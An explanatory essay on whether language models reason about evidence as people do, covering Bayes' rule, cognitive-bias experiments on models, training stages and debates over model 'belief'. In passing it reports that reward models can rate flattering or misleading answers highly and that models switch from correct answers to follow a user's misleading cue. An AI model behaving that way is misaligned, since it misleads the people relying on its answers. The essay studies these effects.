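# Do Language Models Reason About Evidence as People Do?

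## What an epistemic choice is, and three ways reasoners can be alike

Anyone who forms a belief decides where to look, whom to trust, how far to change a view, and when to stop looking. These decisions are epistemic choices ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief). Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make them whenever they answer a factual question or sift search results. Psychologists have spent decades testing how people make such choices, and researchers now give many of the same tests to language models. Whether the models resemble people depends a good deal on what kind of resemblance is meant. Comparing them also requires a standard of good reasoning that is independent of both people and models.

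Two people can make different epistemic choices about the same medical report. Suppose a radiologist writes that a man's chest scan shows a small spot on one lung, probably harmless, and his daughters, Anna and Ruth, both read the report. They choose different things to look for. Anna looks up survival rates for lung cancer, while Ruth asks the hospital for an older scan to find out whether the spot was already there. They also differ over what to count as evidence, since Anna thinks an uncle's cancer is relevant and Ruth does not. Ruth gives the word "probably" a lot of weight and Anna gives it hardly any. Ruth settles on a conclusion that evening, while Anna is still reading a week later. They also differ in how confidently they speak. When their father asks, Ruth tells him the spot is nothing, and Anna says there is maybe a one in five chance that it is something.

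*Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list from the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder. His tasks for a good inquirer include asking good questions, judging the quality of evidence and recognising when one has an answer. The list leaves out how confidently to speak, which matters more for a system whose conclusions reach other people only through what it writes than for a person inquiring in private.

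Both daughters may be reasoning well. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James pointed out that people forming beliefs have two aims, to know the truth and to avoid error, which he called "two separable laws". Someone who believes readily picks up many errors along with many truths. Believing nothing would avoid every error, but it would also mean missing every truth. James was answering W. K. Clifford, who wanted people to withhold belief until the evidence was sufficient. James likened this to a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. He did grant that waiting is nearly always wise in science, where little depends on deciding right away. More depends on a prompt decision when a family has to say yes or no to surgery.

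In *Epistemic Styles*, Flores (2021) tests where a person stands between the two aims by asking whether they would rather gain 101 true beliefs along with 100 false ones, or no new beliefs at all. James treated the answer as a matter of temperament. In *Epistemic style in OCD*, Flores thinks it is more than that, because a person who settles rashly ends up with more false beliefs than a cautious one, and a person who never settles misses truths they could have learned. Some thresholds for settling are therefore better than others, even if several are acceptable. The same essay separates that threshold from the weight a person gives to each piece of evidence. Anna might give the report the same weight as Ruth does but need more evidence before she settles on a belief.

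A person's choices form an epistemic style when they follow a stable pattern in what the person looks for, trusts, weighs and settles on. One of Flores's examples is the paranoid style, in which conspiracies come easily to mind and it takes a great deal of evidence to dislodge a belief. According to Flores, however, people can switch styles, and may reason one way in a philosophy seminar and another way in a bar. A model could also switch from one kind of prompt to another, so a pattern that shows up in a single test is weak evidence of a style.

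### How far a belief should move

Temperament has less of a say over weight. Once the daughters can put numbers on things, probability theory fixes how far a piece of evidence should move them. The rule is Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

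The prior is the probability before the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose Anna's 20% is the right prior for cancer, and a further test gives a result four times as likely with cancer as without it. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 4, or 50%. A reasoner who ends at 35% has underreacted to the test, and one who ends at 70% has overreacted.

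In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper on codebreaking from the Second World War, Turing (2015) called the rule the "factor principle" and measured the weight of evidence in decibans. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a reasoner can add the weights of separate pieces of evidence instead of multiplying their ratios, as long as the pieces are independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false. Turing's example also starts from one in five, the share of men who die of heart failure in his made-up statistics. A man died in his bed, which adds 4.3 decibans in favour of heart failure. His father died of it (3.8 more) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (another 10). The total is 18.1, and subtracting 6 for the prior odds of 1 to 4 leaves 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

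The three responses to the cancer test look like this in the same units:

| Belief after the test, starting from 20% | Likelihood ratio that would justify it | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (underreaction) | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% (Bayes' rule) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 70% (overreaction) | 9.3 | 9.7 |

The reasoner at 35% has treated the test as if it had a bit over half its real weight. Percentage points are a poor measure of that weight. The same test should move a belief from 90% to about 97%, a change of seven points instead of thirty, even though the evidence is worth 6 decibans in both cases.

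Psychologists have names for the common ways people depart from Bayes' rule. Conservatism is changing a belief in the right direction but not far enough, like the reasoner at 35%. Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to the prior. Someone who ignored the prior completely would take "four times likelier" to mean odds of 4 to 1 and answer 80%. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. An order effect occurs when presenting the same evidence or questions in a different order changes the final belief. This can't happen under Bayes' rule, because multiplying the same numbers in any order gives the same product.

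*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a cognitive bias in language models as a systematic, reproducible departure from the correct answer on tasks where one can compute that answer. This definition is clear and testable but narrow. It covers what Anna should conclude from a test result, but not whether she should have stopped reading by Tuesday.

How confidently to speak has its own standard, calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If Anna is well calibrated, about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely are true. But a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will also be well calibrated, even though the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. So researchers often also check whether a reasoner is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

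### How a language model comes to have an answer

Language models learn to answer questions through a process that no person goes through. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on model training, describes its stages. In pretraining, a neural network reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?", as if it were writing a list of quiz questions.

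Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model instructions paired with good responses, which it learns to imitate. In preference tuning, they reward answers that people prefer. A smaller network trained to predict those preferences usually scores the answers, and the handbook warns that it can score flattering or misleading answers too highly. More recently, developers have added tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks, which a program marks. Different stages of training have therefore favoured likely text, good imitation, pleasing replies and correct results, and these goals may favour different ways of treating the same evidence.

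Many recent models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The training template in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), for example, has a small model write its reasoning in one marked space and its answer in a later one. A chain of thought reads like a person thinking aloud, but it may not describe what produced the answer. When researchers speak of a model's "belief", they can mean just the answer or probability that it gives and acts on. Whether "belief" is a good word for this is a separate dispute.

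### The same answers, the same errors, the same process

Two reasoners can be alike in giving the same answers, making the same errors, or using the same process. It is easy to infer one kind of likeness from another. *LLMorphism* (2026) notes that this inference is not valid, and attributes it to people mostly seeing each other's thinking through language, which makes similar language look like similar thought.

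Two reasoners who agreed on every possible question would also share their errors, but tests only sample those questions, and the reported results tend to be a similar score or an effect in the same direction. Two pupils can both get 70% and miss entirely different questions. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a shared effect but different error rates when they gave 13 classic psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and compared the results with published human data. In one task the reasoner sees a string of letters and says whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance. Both people and models wrongly say "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-matching letters, but the models said it to 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for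 people. All but three of the models answered directly, without a chain of thought, and those three were the only ones to beat people at telling real matches from lures. The result may therefore reflect direct answering more than language models in general.

Models and people can get the same question wrong in different ways. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) tested recall of digit strings and reports that, in one set-up, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models tended to reproduce the whole string with a digit or two wrong in the middle, which people rarely do.

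Shared errors are better evidence of likeness than shared scores. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) looked at 160 problems that ask for the best explanation. People got 82.5% right on the problems that the model DeepSeek-R1 solved, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the problems rather than reciting memorised answers, which seems fair. It is a weaker sign that they reasoned as people do, because a confusing problem may be hard whatever method a reasoner uses.

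LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, get closer to the cause of the errors. They used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the hidden rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they searched for a small change to the correct rule, written as a program, that would produce exactly that answer. They found one for about half of the errors in both people and reasoning models. Both groups tended to adopt rules that were too simple and fitted only some of the examples. Of the human errors where the rule fitted only some examples, 41% on one of the two puzzle sets matched a rule that worked for the first example or examples on the screen but failed on later ones. People seem to have settled on a rule early, but LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues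 note that their method shows only which rule someone ended up with, not how they reached it. Often it cannot even identify a single rule, because two different programs would explain a typical human error.

In the cancer test, too, different reasoning can lead to the same answer. A reasoner who says 70% may have overrated the test, or may have remembered the prior as 37% and then followed Bayes' rule perfectly. These mistakes would need different corrections. People can also reason the same way and reach different answers, since two people who both follow the rule exactly will end at 50% and 17% if one starts from 20% and the other from 5%.

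Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical form that carries out the method. Brains and computer chips differ in physical form, so a claim that people and models share a process has to be about method. Bayes' rule belongs to the level of the problem because it describes the ideal solution. Comparing a system with Bayes' rule can still be useful when the system only roughly approximates it, because the departures show what a theory of the method has to explain.

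Researchers can also examine the internal workings of models. Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness active each time. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) first gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes to complete. For example, if soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, but people and models both tend to miss this. The researchers then disturbed two kinds of artificial neuron, those that respond to a scene's particular content and those that respond to its abstract structure. They found that the content-sensitive neurons did most to make the models' answers resemble people's. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns. The intervention supports this conclusion for models,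 but the evidence for people is only behavioural, since nobody can run the same experiment on them.

All such comparisons depend on fair conditions. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while the model gets only the question. A difference in scores can then come from how the test was given rather than from a difference in competence. Unequal conditions can also favour the models, as in the letter task, where the earlier letters stayed visible to them.

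Resembling people is also different from being right. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) classified answers by whether they were correct and whether they resembled human ones, using twelve tasks designed to expose human biases and seven models that have since been replaced. GPT-4 gave the correct answer with sound reasoning 69% of the time. It made the typical human mistake in 4% of its answers and some other mistake in 15%. The scenes about soup and stoves show the same difference in newer models. People got 71% of them right, while GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, and both resembled people less closely than weaker models did. Google's small gemma-4-12b, whose answers best fitted the human ones, scored 61%. Making DeepSeek-R1 more human on that test would have made it less accurate. On another *CogBattery* task, becoming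 more human would have improved most models. When asked to name a colour while ignoring a conflicting colour word, people were right 93% of the time and the models, on average, 56%.

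## Why models might, or might not, inherit human ways of forming beliefs

A model trained on human writing may pick up human habits of reasoning along with human knowledge. Later training may strengthen or weaken those habits.

### What each stage of training rewards

The simplest argument for inheritance comes from pretraining. The network gives a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose many passages describe a positive screening test for a rare disease. In 80% of them the writer neglects the base rate and concludes that the patient is probably ill, and in the other 20% the writer correctly concludes that the patient is probably healthy. A network that gives these conclusions probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average penalty of 0.50, while one that gives 80% to the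 correct conclusion and 20% to the mistaken one has an average penalty of 1.33. The penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often people write each conclusion, so training pushes the network to repeat the mistake about as often as people make it.

The same network is also trained on statistics textbooks, where nearly everyone gets the problem right, and it can lower its penalty further by inferring what kind of writer it is predicting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining as learning to simulate many characters, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the assistant. On this view, a model learns both hasty and careful reasoning, and later training influences which it uses. Writers also seldom mention the pages they skimmed and discarded, or why they stopped reading, so the argument that models inherit human habits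 is weaker for how they search and when they stop than for how they draw conclusions.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gathered transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability language models assigned to the participants' responses. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, base models, which have only been pretrained, nearly always predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average gap was small: 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. It grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of instruction-tuned Qwen models. Reasoning tasks were among those with the largest gaps. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's biases from text and that training for correct answers then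 overwrites them. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

Preference tuning can pass on errors in how people judge answers. If raters find an answer convincing even though it neglects the base rate, their choices train the reward model (the smaller network that scores answers) to rate such answers highly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that the language model may then reproduce or even amplify the raters' biases. Developers build reward models from pretrained models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the choice of base model also has a systematic, persistent effect on what they reward.

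But people also approve of behaviour that they don't manage themselves. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict human decisions in games. In games with many rounds, such as bargaining, people react to what the other player has done, and base models predicted their decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games played only once, people stay closer to the strategies recommended in game theory, and post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards behaviour that people endorse and away from how people actually behave. If the same holds for beliefs, post-training should remove the errors that raters can recognise but leave those that raters share without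 noticing.

Training on checkable answers should remove more human error than other kinds of training, because fluent wording doesn't affect the score. But it works directly only on tasks with an answer key, and questions such as whom to trust or when to stop reading usually don't have one.

### Where biases arise

Researchers can swap the later training between models to find out which stage matters most. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instruction data that developers had originally used with them. They fine-tuned each model on each set with three random seeds, then scored the twelve fine-tuned models on 32 biases. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version containing a misleading element. For example, one neutral question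 asked what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the biased version first asked whether it would be more than 74%. Scores run from -1 to 1, and a positive score means the answer moved in the direction expected of people.

Itzhak and colleagues found that models built from the same pretrained model had more similar bias scores than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that pretraining mattered more. On a clustering measure with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014, so even the models that shared pretraining clustered only loosely. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B fine-tuned by other developers showed the same pattern. The two main models also differed in architecture, so their pretraining text may not explain all of the difference. The experiment swapped only instruction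 data, so it does not show the effect of preference tuning or of training on checkable answers.

A bias that comes from pretraining isn't necessarily a human one. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, the original fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.50, while OLMo's scored -0.32, the opposite of the human tendency. Most of the swapped models kept the direction of their pretrained model's bias. T5 and OLMo both learned from human text, so simple copying of human errors can't explain the result.

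Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied the internal mechanism behind models' tendency to follow misleading cues. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong option, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B", and counted how often models switched from answers they had got right without the cue. They then reset eight attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, to their state without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switches in three models, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

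These heads exist before post-training. Most base models already followed cues in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answered correctly, so there were few right answers for a cue to change. Fine-tuning one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 200 ordinary assistant replies was enough to make it follow cues in chat format, even though none of the replies contained a cue. A developer can therefore produce this behaviour without rewarding agreement with the user.

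More surprisingly, wrong cues had more influence on the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models after the last training stage in 12 of 13 tests, even though that stage rewarded answers that a program could verify. Perhaps the training problems contained few misleading remarks, so a model gained nothing by learning to ignore them. Whatever the cause, rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee that a model will handle what other people say better. Gupta and colleagues found that the same heads play only a modest part when models answer in their own words, so the result may not extend far beyond multiple choice. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports something similar for social stereotypes in three small models, where post-training changed how strong the stereotypes were but largely left them in the same places in the network.

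### Echoed answers and reasoned answers

In 2024, the AI researcher Owain Evans said he thought that a language model's immediate answer to a question usually comes from human texts that are relevant to the question and resemble the sources that led to true answers during fine-tuning. For example, GPT-3.5 immediately answered "No" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The theorem's proof is famously long, and Evans was confident that the model had not evaluated it before answering. A model may be able to give good reasons afterwards, but those reasons did not produce the answer. When it writes out its reasoning first, the steps are more likely to determine its conclusion, though they don't always.

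Evans thought people were fairly similar to models. Many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem, but few have worked through its proof. People also use both quick intuition and slow, explicit reasoning, and experts develop good intuitions through long practice of explicit reasoning. He suggested that developers could improve a model's immediate answers in a similar way, by training it on conclusions it had reached through written reasoning. He called parts of the account speculative and allowed for exceptions. A model can do some reasoning internally, such as working out whether Eisenhower was born before Orwell, but GPT-4 struggled when the birth years were close.

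Evans also argued that immediate answers draw on many writers at once rather than repeating a single human text, somewhat as an average of forecasts draws on many forecasters. Such averages beat most individual forecasters. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from one writer to the next, but not mistakes that most writers share. If he was right, immediate answers should inherit the most widespread human biases and few of those particular to individual writers.

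The comparison with quick and slow thinking also suggests that longer reasoning should make models less biased. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, using 30 management scenarios that covered six biases. Models that reasoned first were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly, and bias did not reliably fall as the reasoning got longer. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, went in the same direction as in people. For four of the other five biases, all seven models leaned the opposite way. With five scenarios per bias, only the reversal for framing (the effect of describing the same option as a gain or a loss) was statistically reliable.

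The models' reasoning in this experiment was often short, and GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens no matter how many it was allowed. Results from management scenarios may also not carry over to tasks in which a model has to look for evidence. Still, the models leaned the opposite way on most of the common human biases, which they should not have done if they had simply inherited them.

### Seven proposed differences

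Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think that people and language models reach their answers differently, even when the answers are similar. They describe a language model as taking a random walk through a network of tokens, with each step chosen by its probability, and say that nothing in this process is directed at truth. They divide human judgement into seven stages and identify a difference between people and models at each one.

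| Difference | People | Language models | Behaviour it predicts in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text | Missing sarcasm, anger or threats |
| Parsing | Take in a whole situation | Split text into tokens | Errors that depend on spelling or formatting |
| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations between words | Accepting physical impossibilities, losing track of who believes what |
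| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that direct their thinking | Have no aims of their own | Nothing specific |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations in text | Failing on unfamiliar or hypothetical causes |
| Metacognition | Monitor their own uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output | Sounding confident when wrong, failing to abstain |
| Value | Make judgements that express who they are and have real stakes | Predict likely text | Nothing specific |

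Researchers can test five of these through behaviour, provided the tests are fair. For grounding, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a model that reads a transcript and treats "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. They think a person would notice the threat from the speaker's voice and face, but a person with only the transcript wouldn't have those either. Parsing is easier to test, since a researcher can change a word's spelling without changing its meaning. A model's vocabulary might split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", or handle a negative prefix badly, which would cause errors unlike any a human reader makes.

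The evidence on experience is less favourable to Quattrociocchi and colleagues' case. GPT-5.2 made fewer mistakes than people on everyday scenes like the soup on the stove, so a system can answer such questions without any experience of cooking. On causality, they cite studies in which models did much worse on causal relationships that were hypothetical or new to them. These results count against the models tested, but the claim that language models in general build no causal models goes much further, and a later model could refute it.

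Metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, bears most directly on epistemic choices because it governs when to stop and how confidently to speak. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." A model does have to produce a next token, but it can still write "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such statements as mere wording, with no internal signal of confidence behind them. Researchers can also test whether a model says it is unsure more often on the questions it gets wrong. If it does, those statements carry information about its reliability, whatever goes on inside it.

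Motivation and value concern only the mechanism behind a judgement. People's emotions and goals direct their attention, and a bad judgement can lose them a relationship or a job. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that training on human approval makes a model behave as if it had preferences. If so, its behaviour can't show that it lacks preferences. Stakes affect how people treat evidence, but a model may also respond to stakes described in a prompt without having any of its own.

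They use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that people feel they know something without having judged the evidence for it. They say Epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate and well calibrated. Some of the same authors have compared how models and people rate news sources, but no score on such a test could refute this claim, because it is about how answers are produced and what readers then neglect to do.

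In *Beyond Epistemia*, a July 2026 reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it. They argue that treating tokenisation as the counterpart of perception already assumes that people and models are comparable reasoners whose processes have matching stages. Moving a pen may be necessary for writing a legal argument, they point out, but it does not correspond to interpreting the argument. They also think that Quattrociocchi and colleagues overrate human reasoning, since people often mistake correlation for cause, speak with misplaced confidence and fail to withhold judgement. Much of people's reliability comes from written records, replication and review by others. The seven-stage comparison also leaves out the search tools and users around a model.

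Cabitza and Colombo would rather evaluate the whole practice in which people use a model. A telescope doesn't see as an observer does, and a database has no memories, yet both contribute to knowledge when people check and interpret their output. This is a good objection to the seven-stage diagram, but it doesn't make models any more like people, and Cabitza and Colombo deny that models understand what they produce. Researchers can still compare epistemic choices without matching up any stages, by giving people and models the same evidence and seeing what they do with it. The telescope is also an imperfect analogy for a model with search tools, because such a model can choose what to look at and when to stop.

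### Whether a different method rules out judgement

Whether a system has an ability depends on how well its method extends to new cases, not on whether people use the same method. Concluding that models don't really judge because they work differently from people is an example of what Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call "mechanistic chauvinism". They illustrate the point with addition. A network that has learned a general method can add, even if no person has ever used that method. A system that looks up every sum in a table of memorised answers can't add, because it fails on any sum missing from the table.

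Knowing what a system was trained to do isn't enough to tell us how it does it. Millière and Rathkopf describe research in which a small network trained on a form of addition memorised individual answers and also developed a general method. The memorised answers interfered with the general method until later training removed them. A single training goal had therefore produced both ways of answering in the same network. Similarly, knowing that a language model predicts tokens doesn't tell us whether it evaluates evidence to predict them.

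Similar answers from models and people also don't establish that both form beliefs in the same way. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) gives the example of digital and mechanical clocks, which show the same time by different means.

One objection to Millière and Rathkopf is that people must be the standard, because human thinking is the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities but deny that every ability must work the human way. Whether models make judgements then depends largely on what "judgement" means. If it means responding suitably to evidence and revising when the evidence changes, experiments can show how far a model does it. If it requires a body, feelings or something to lose, present models don't judge, but this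 follows from the definition, and we can infer little from it about how they will treat a lab report. The stricter meaning may still matter for responsibility, because a doctor can answer for a wrong diagnosis in a way that a model can't. That is a reason to care who makes the final decision.

### Belief as a useful description

The word "belief" raises the same problem. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and states that there are no beliefs inside a language model. It argues that people think otherwise because they readily attribute mental states to anything that can converse with them.

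Interpretationists, by contrast, hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to use this test without accepting it as a theory of belief. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" whenever its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. A programmer can then say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and predict what it will write, without settling whether it believes anything.

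Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a model's answers can be predicted from its degree of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for a probability or a decision. Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer its degree of belief as a single number, then predicted the remaining answers from that number. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

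Some prompts posed the same decision in different words. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability *p* is above one third, because 2*p* is then greater than 1 − *p*. The same threshold applies when the prompt says that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was phrased as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder show in detail, came closest to the correct thresholds in every version. It adjusted to penalties that existed only in the prompt, so at least this part of human judgement does not require having something to lose.

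Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that models have beliefs. Their cases were single decisions about yes-or-no questions. They also caution against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the same means as people.

A model's beliefs may also be less settled than a person's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says it is often useful to describe models as having beliefs, but that these depend far more on context than the beliefs of people or animals. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked the model for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written.

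## Experiments on changing a belief when evidence arrives

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described a problem about two bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Someone tosses a coin to pick a bag, draws twelve chips, replacing each before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. People typically put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%. The right answer is 97%, because each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, each blue chip divides them by 7/3, and there are four more reds than blues. The draws provide 14.7 decibans of evidence, so a person who answers 75% shows strong conservatism, giving the evidence about a third of its real weight.

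Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, set out formulas for this and other departures from Bayes' rule. In the simplest, the new belief lies somewhere between the old one and the correct one:

new belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × correct posterior

A reasoner with χ at 0.5 goes half way. After the cancer test, which should raise 20% to 50%, they would stop at 35%. Another formula, which comes from the economist David Grether, works on the odds:

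posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. A β below 1 gives the evidence too little weight, and an α below 1 produces base-rate neglect. With a β of 0.55, this formula turns 20% into 35% after the cancer test, just as the first formula does. The two formulas give different answers when the test is much better. If a result is 1,000 times as likely with cancer as without it, the right answer is 99.6%, but the first formula gives 60% and the second gives 92%. Both formulas can fit a single underreaction, so a researcher needs several tests of different strengths to find out which one fits a person.

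### Do the answers fit together?

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the exact likelihoods, but a researcher can ask the reasoner to estimate them. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a task that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji had given to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The reasoner estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, learns that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) recently performed surgery, and then estimates the chance again. The reasoner also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Under Bayes' rule, these percentages and the first estimate determine what the second estimate should be. The task therefore tests whether a reasoner's answers are consistent with one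 another, regardless of whether the figures are accurate for real hospitals.

Vitali and Banaji collected 420 responses from each model and compared them with answers from 294 people. Both the people and the models gave second estimates close to what their own figures implied, but those figures were very different. People tended to allow that some nurses perform surgery, while the models put the share at exactly 0% in 99% to 100% of responses. If nurses never operate, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and the only consistent answer is 100%. The models tended to answer slightly below that, GPT-4o more so than Claude.

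Part of the shortfall came from the order of the questions. In the half of the sessions where Claude gave the percentages first, its revised belief was 100% in all 210 responses. When it had to revise its belief before giving the percentages, its median answer was 95%. Moving from 67%, Claude's typical first estimate for the man, to 95% would be correct if surgery were about nine and a half times as likely for a doctor as for a nurse, but Claude then put the nurses' share at zero. Vitali and Banaji measured these order effects on a scale from 0, where the order made no difference, to 1, where every answer in one order was higher than every answer in the other. Claude scored .74, GPT-4o .54 and people .33. Perhaps writing the percentages down made the models more likely to use them, since a model's own earlier answers are part of the text it continues.

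The 420 responses from one model are repeated answers from a single system, so they are not equivalent to responses from 420 people, even though the sample sizes look similar. A set of 210 identical answers is closer to one participant answering the same question 210 times. The results describe only two models, from August 2024 and February 2025, which their developers have since replaced.

### Bayesian hypocrisy

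Cao and colleagues had also found that people who use base rates themselves condemn others for doing so, a pattern they called Bayesian hypocrisy. Vitali and Banaji tested for it in the models, with 840 responses from each, and compared the results with those of 348 people. Each person or model first worked through a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had spoken to air traffic control, and then answered some unrelated trivia questions. The next problem described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a "Person X" who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. Each person or model rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just this opinion was on a scale from 1 to 7.

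People's median ratings were between 3 and 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 on every scale and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest possible mark for fairness and justice in every response. In a smaller experiment, the models could award Person X up to 30 cents of imaginary money. Claude typically gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents to one who thought the two were equally likely, while GPT-4o gave nearly the same to both. People were also less severe when the jobs were butcher, firefighter or construction worker, but the models judged Person X just as harshly.

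The charge of hypocrisy fits people better than the models. Suppose the prior chance of being a doctor is 70% for the man and 30% for the woman, and a doctor is ten times as likely as a nurse to perform surgery. If both perform surgery, the chance of being a doctor rises to 96% for him and 81% for her. Anyone who thinks that some nurses perform surgery and that more doctors are men should therefore agree with Person X, yet in one of the 2019 experiments 93% of people said that the two were equally likely to be doctors. If nurses never perform surgery, both are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. GPT-4o and Claude nearly always gave nurses a 0% chance of performing surgery in the hospital task, so they were consistent when they rated Person X's opinion inaccurate.

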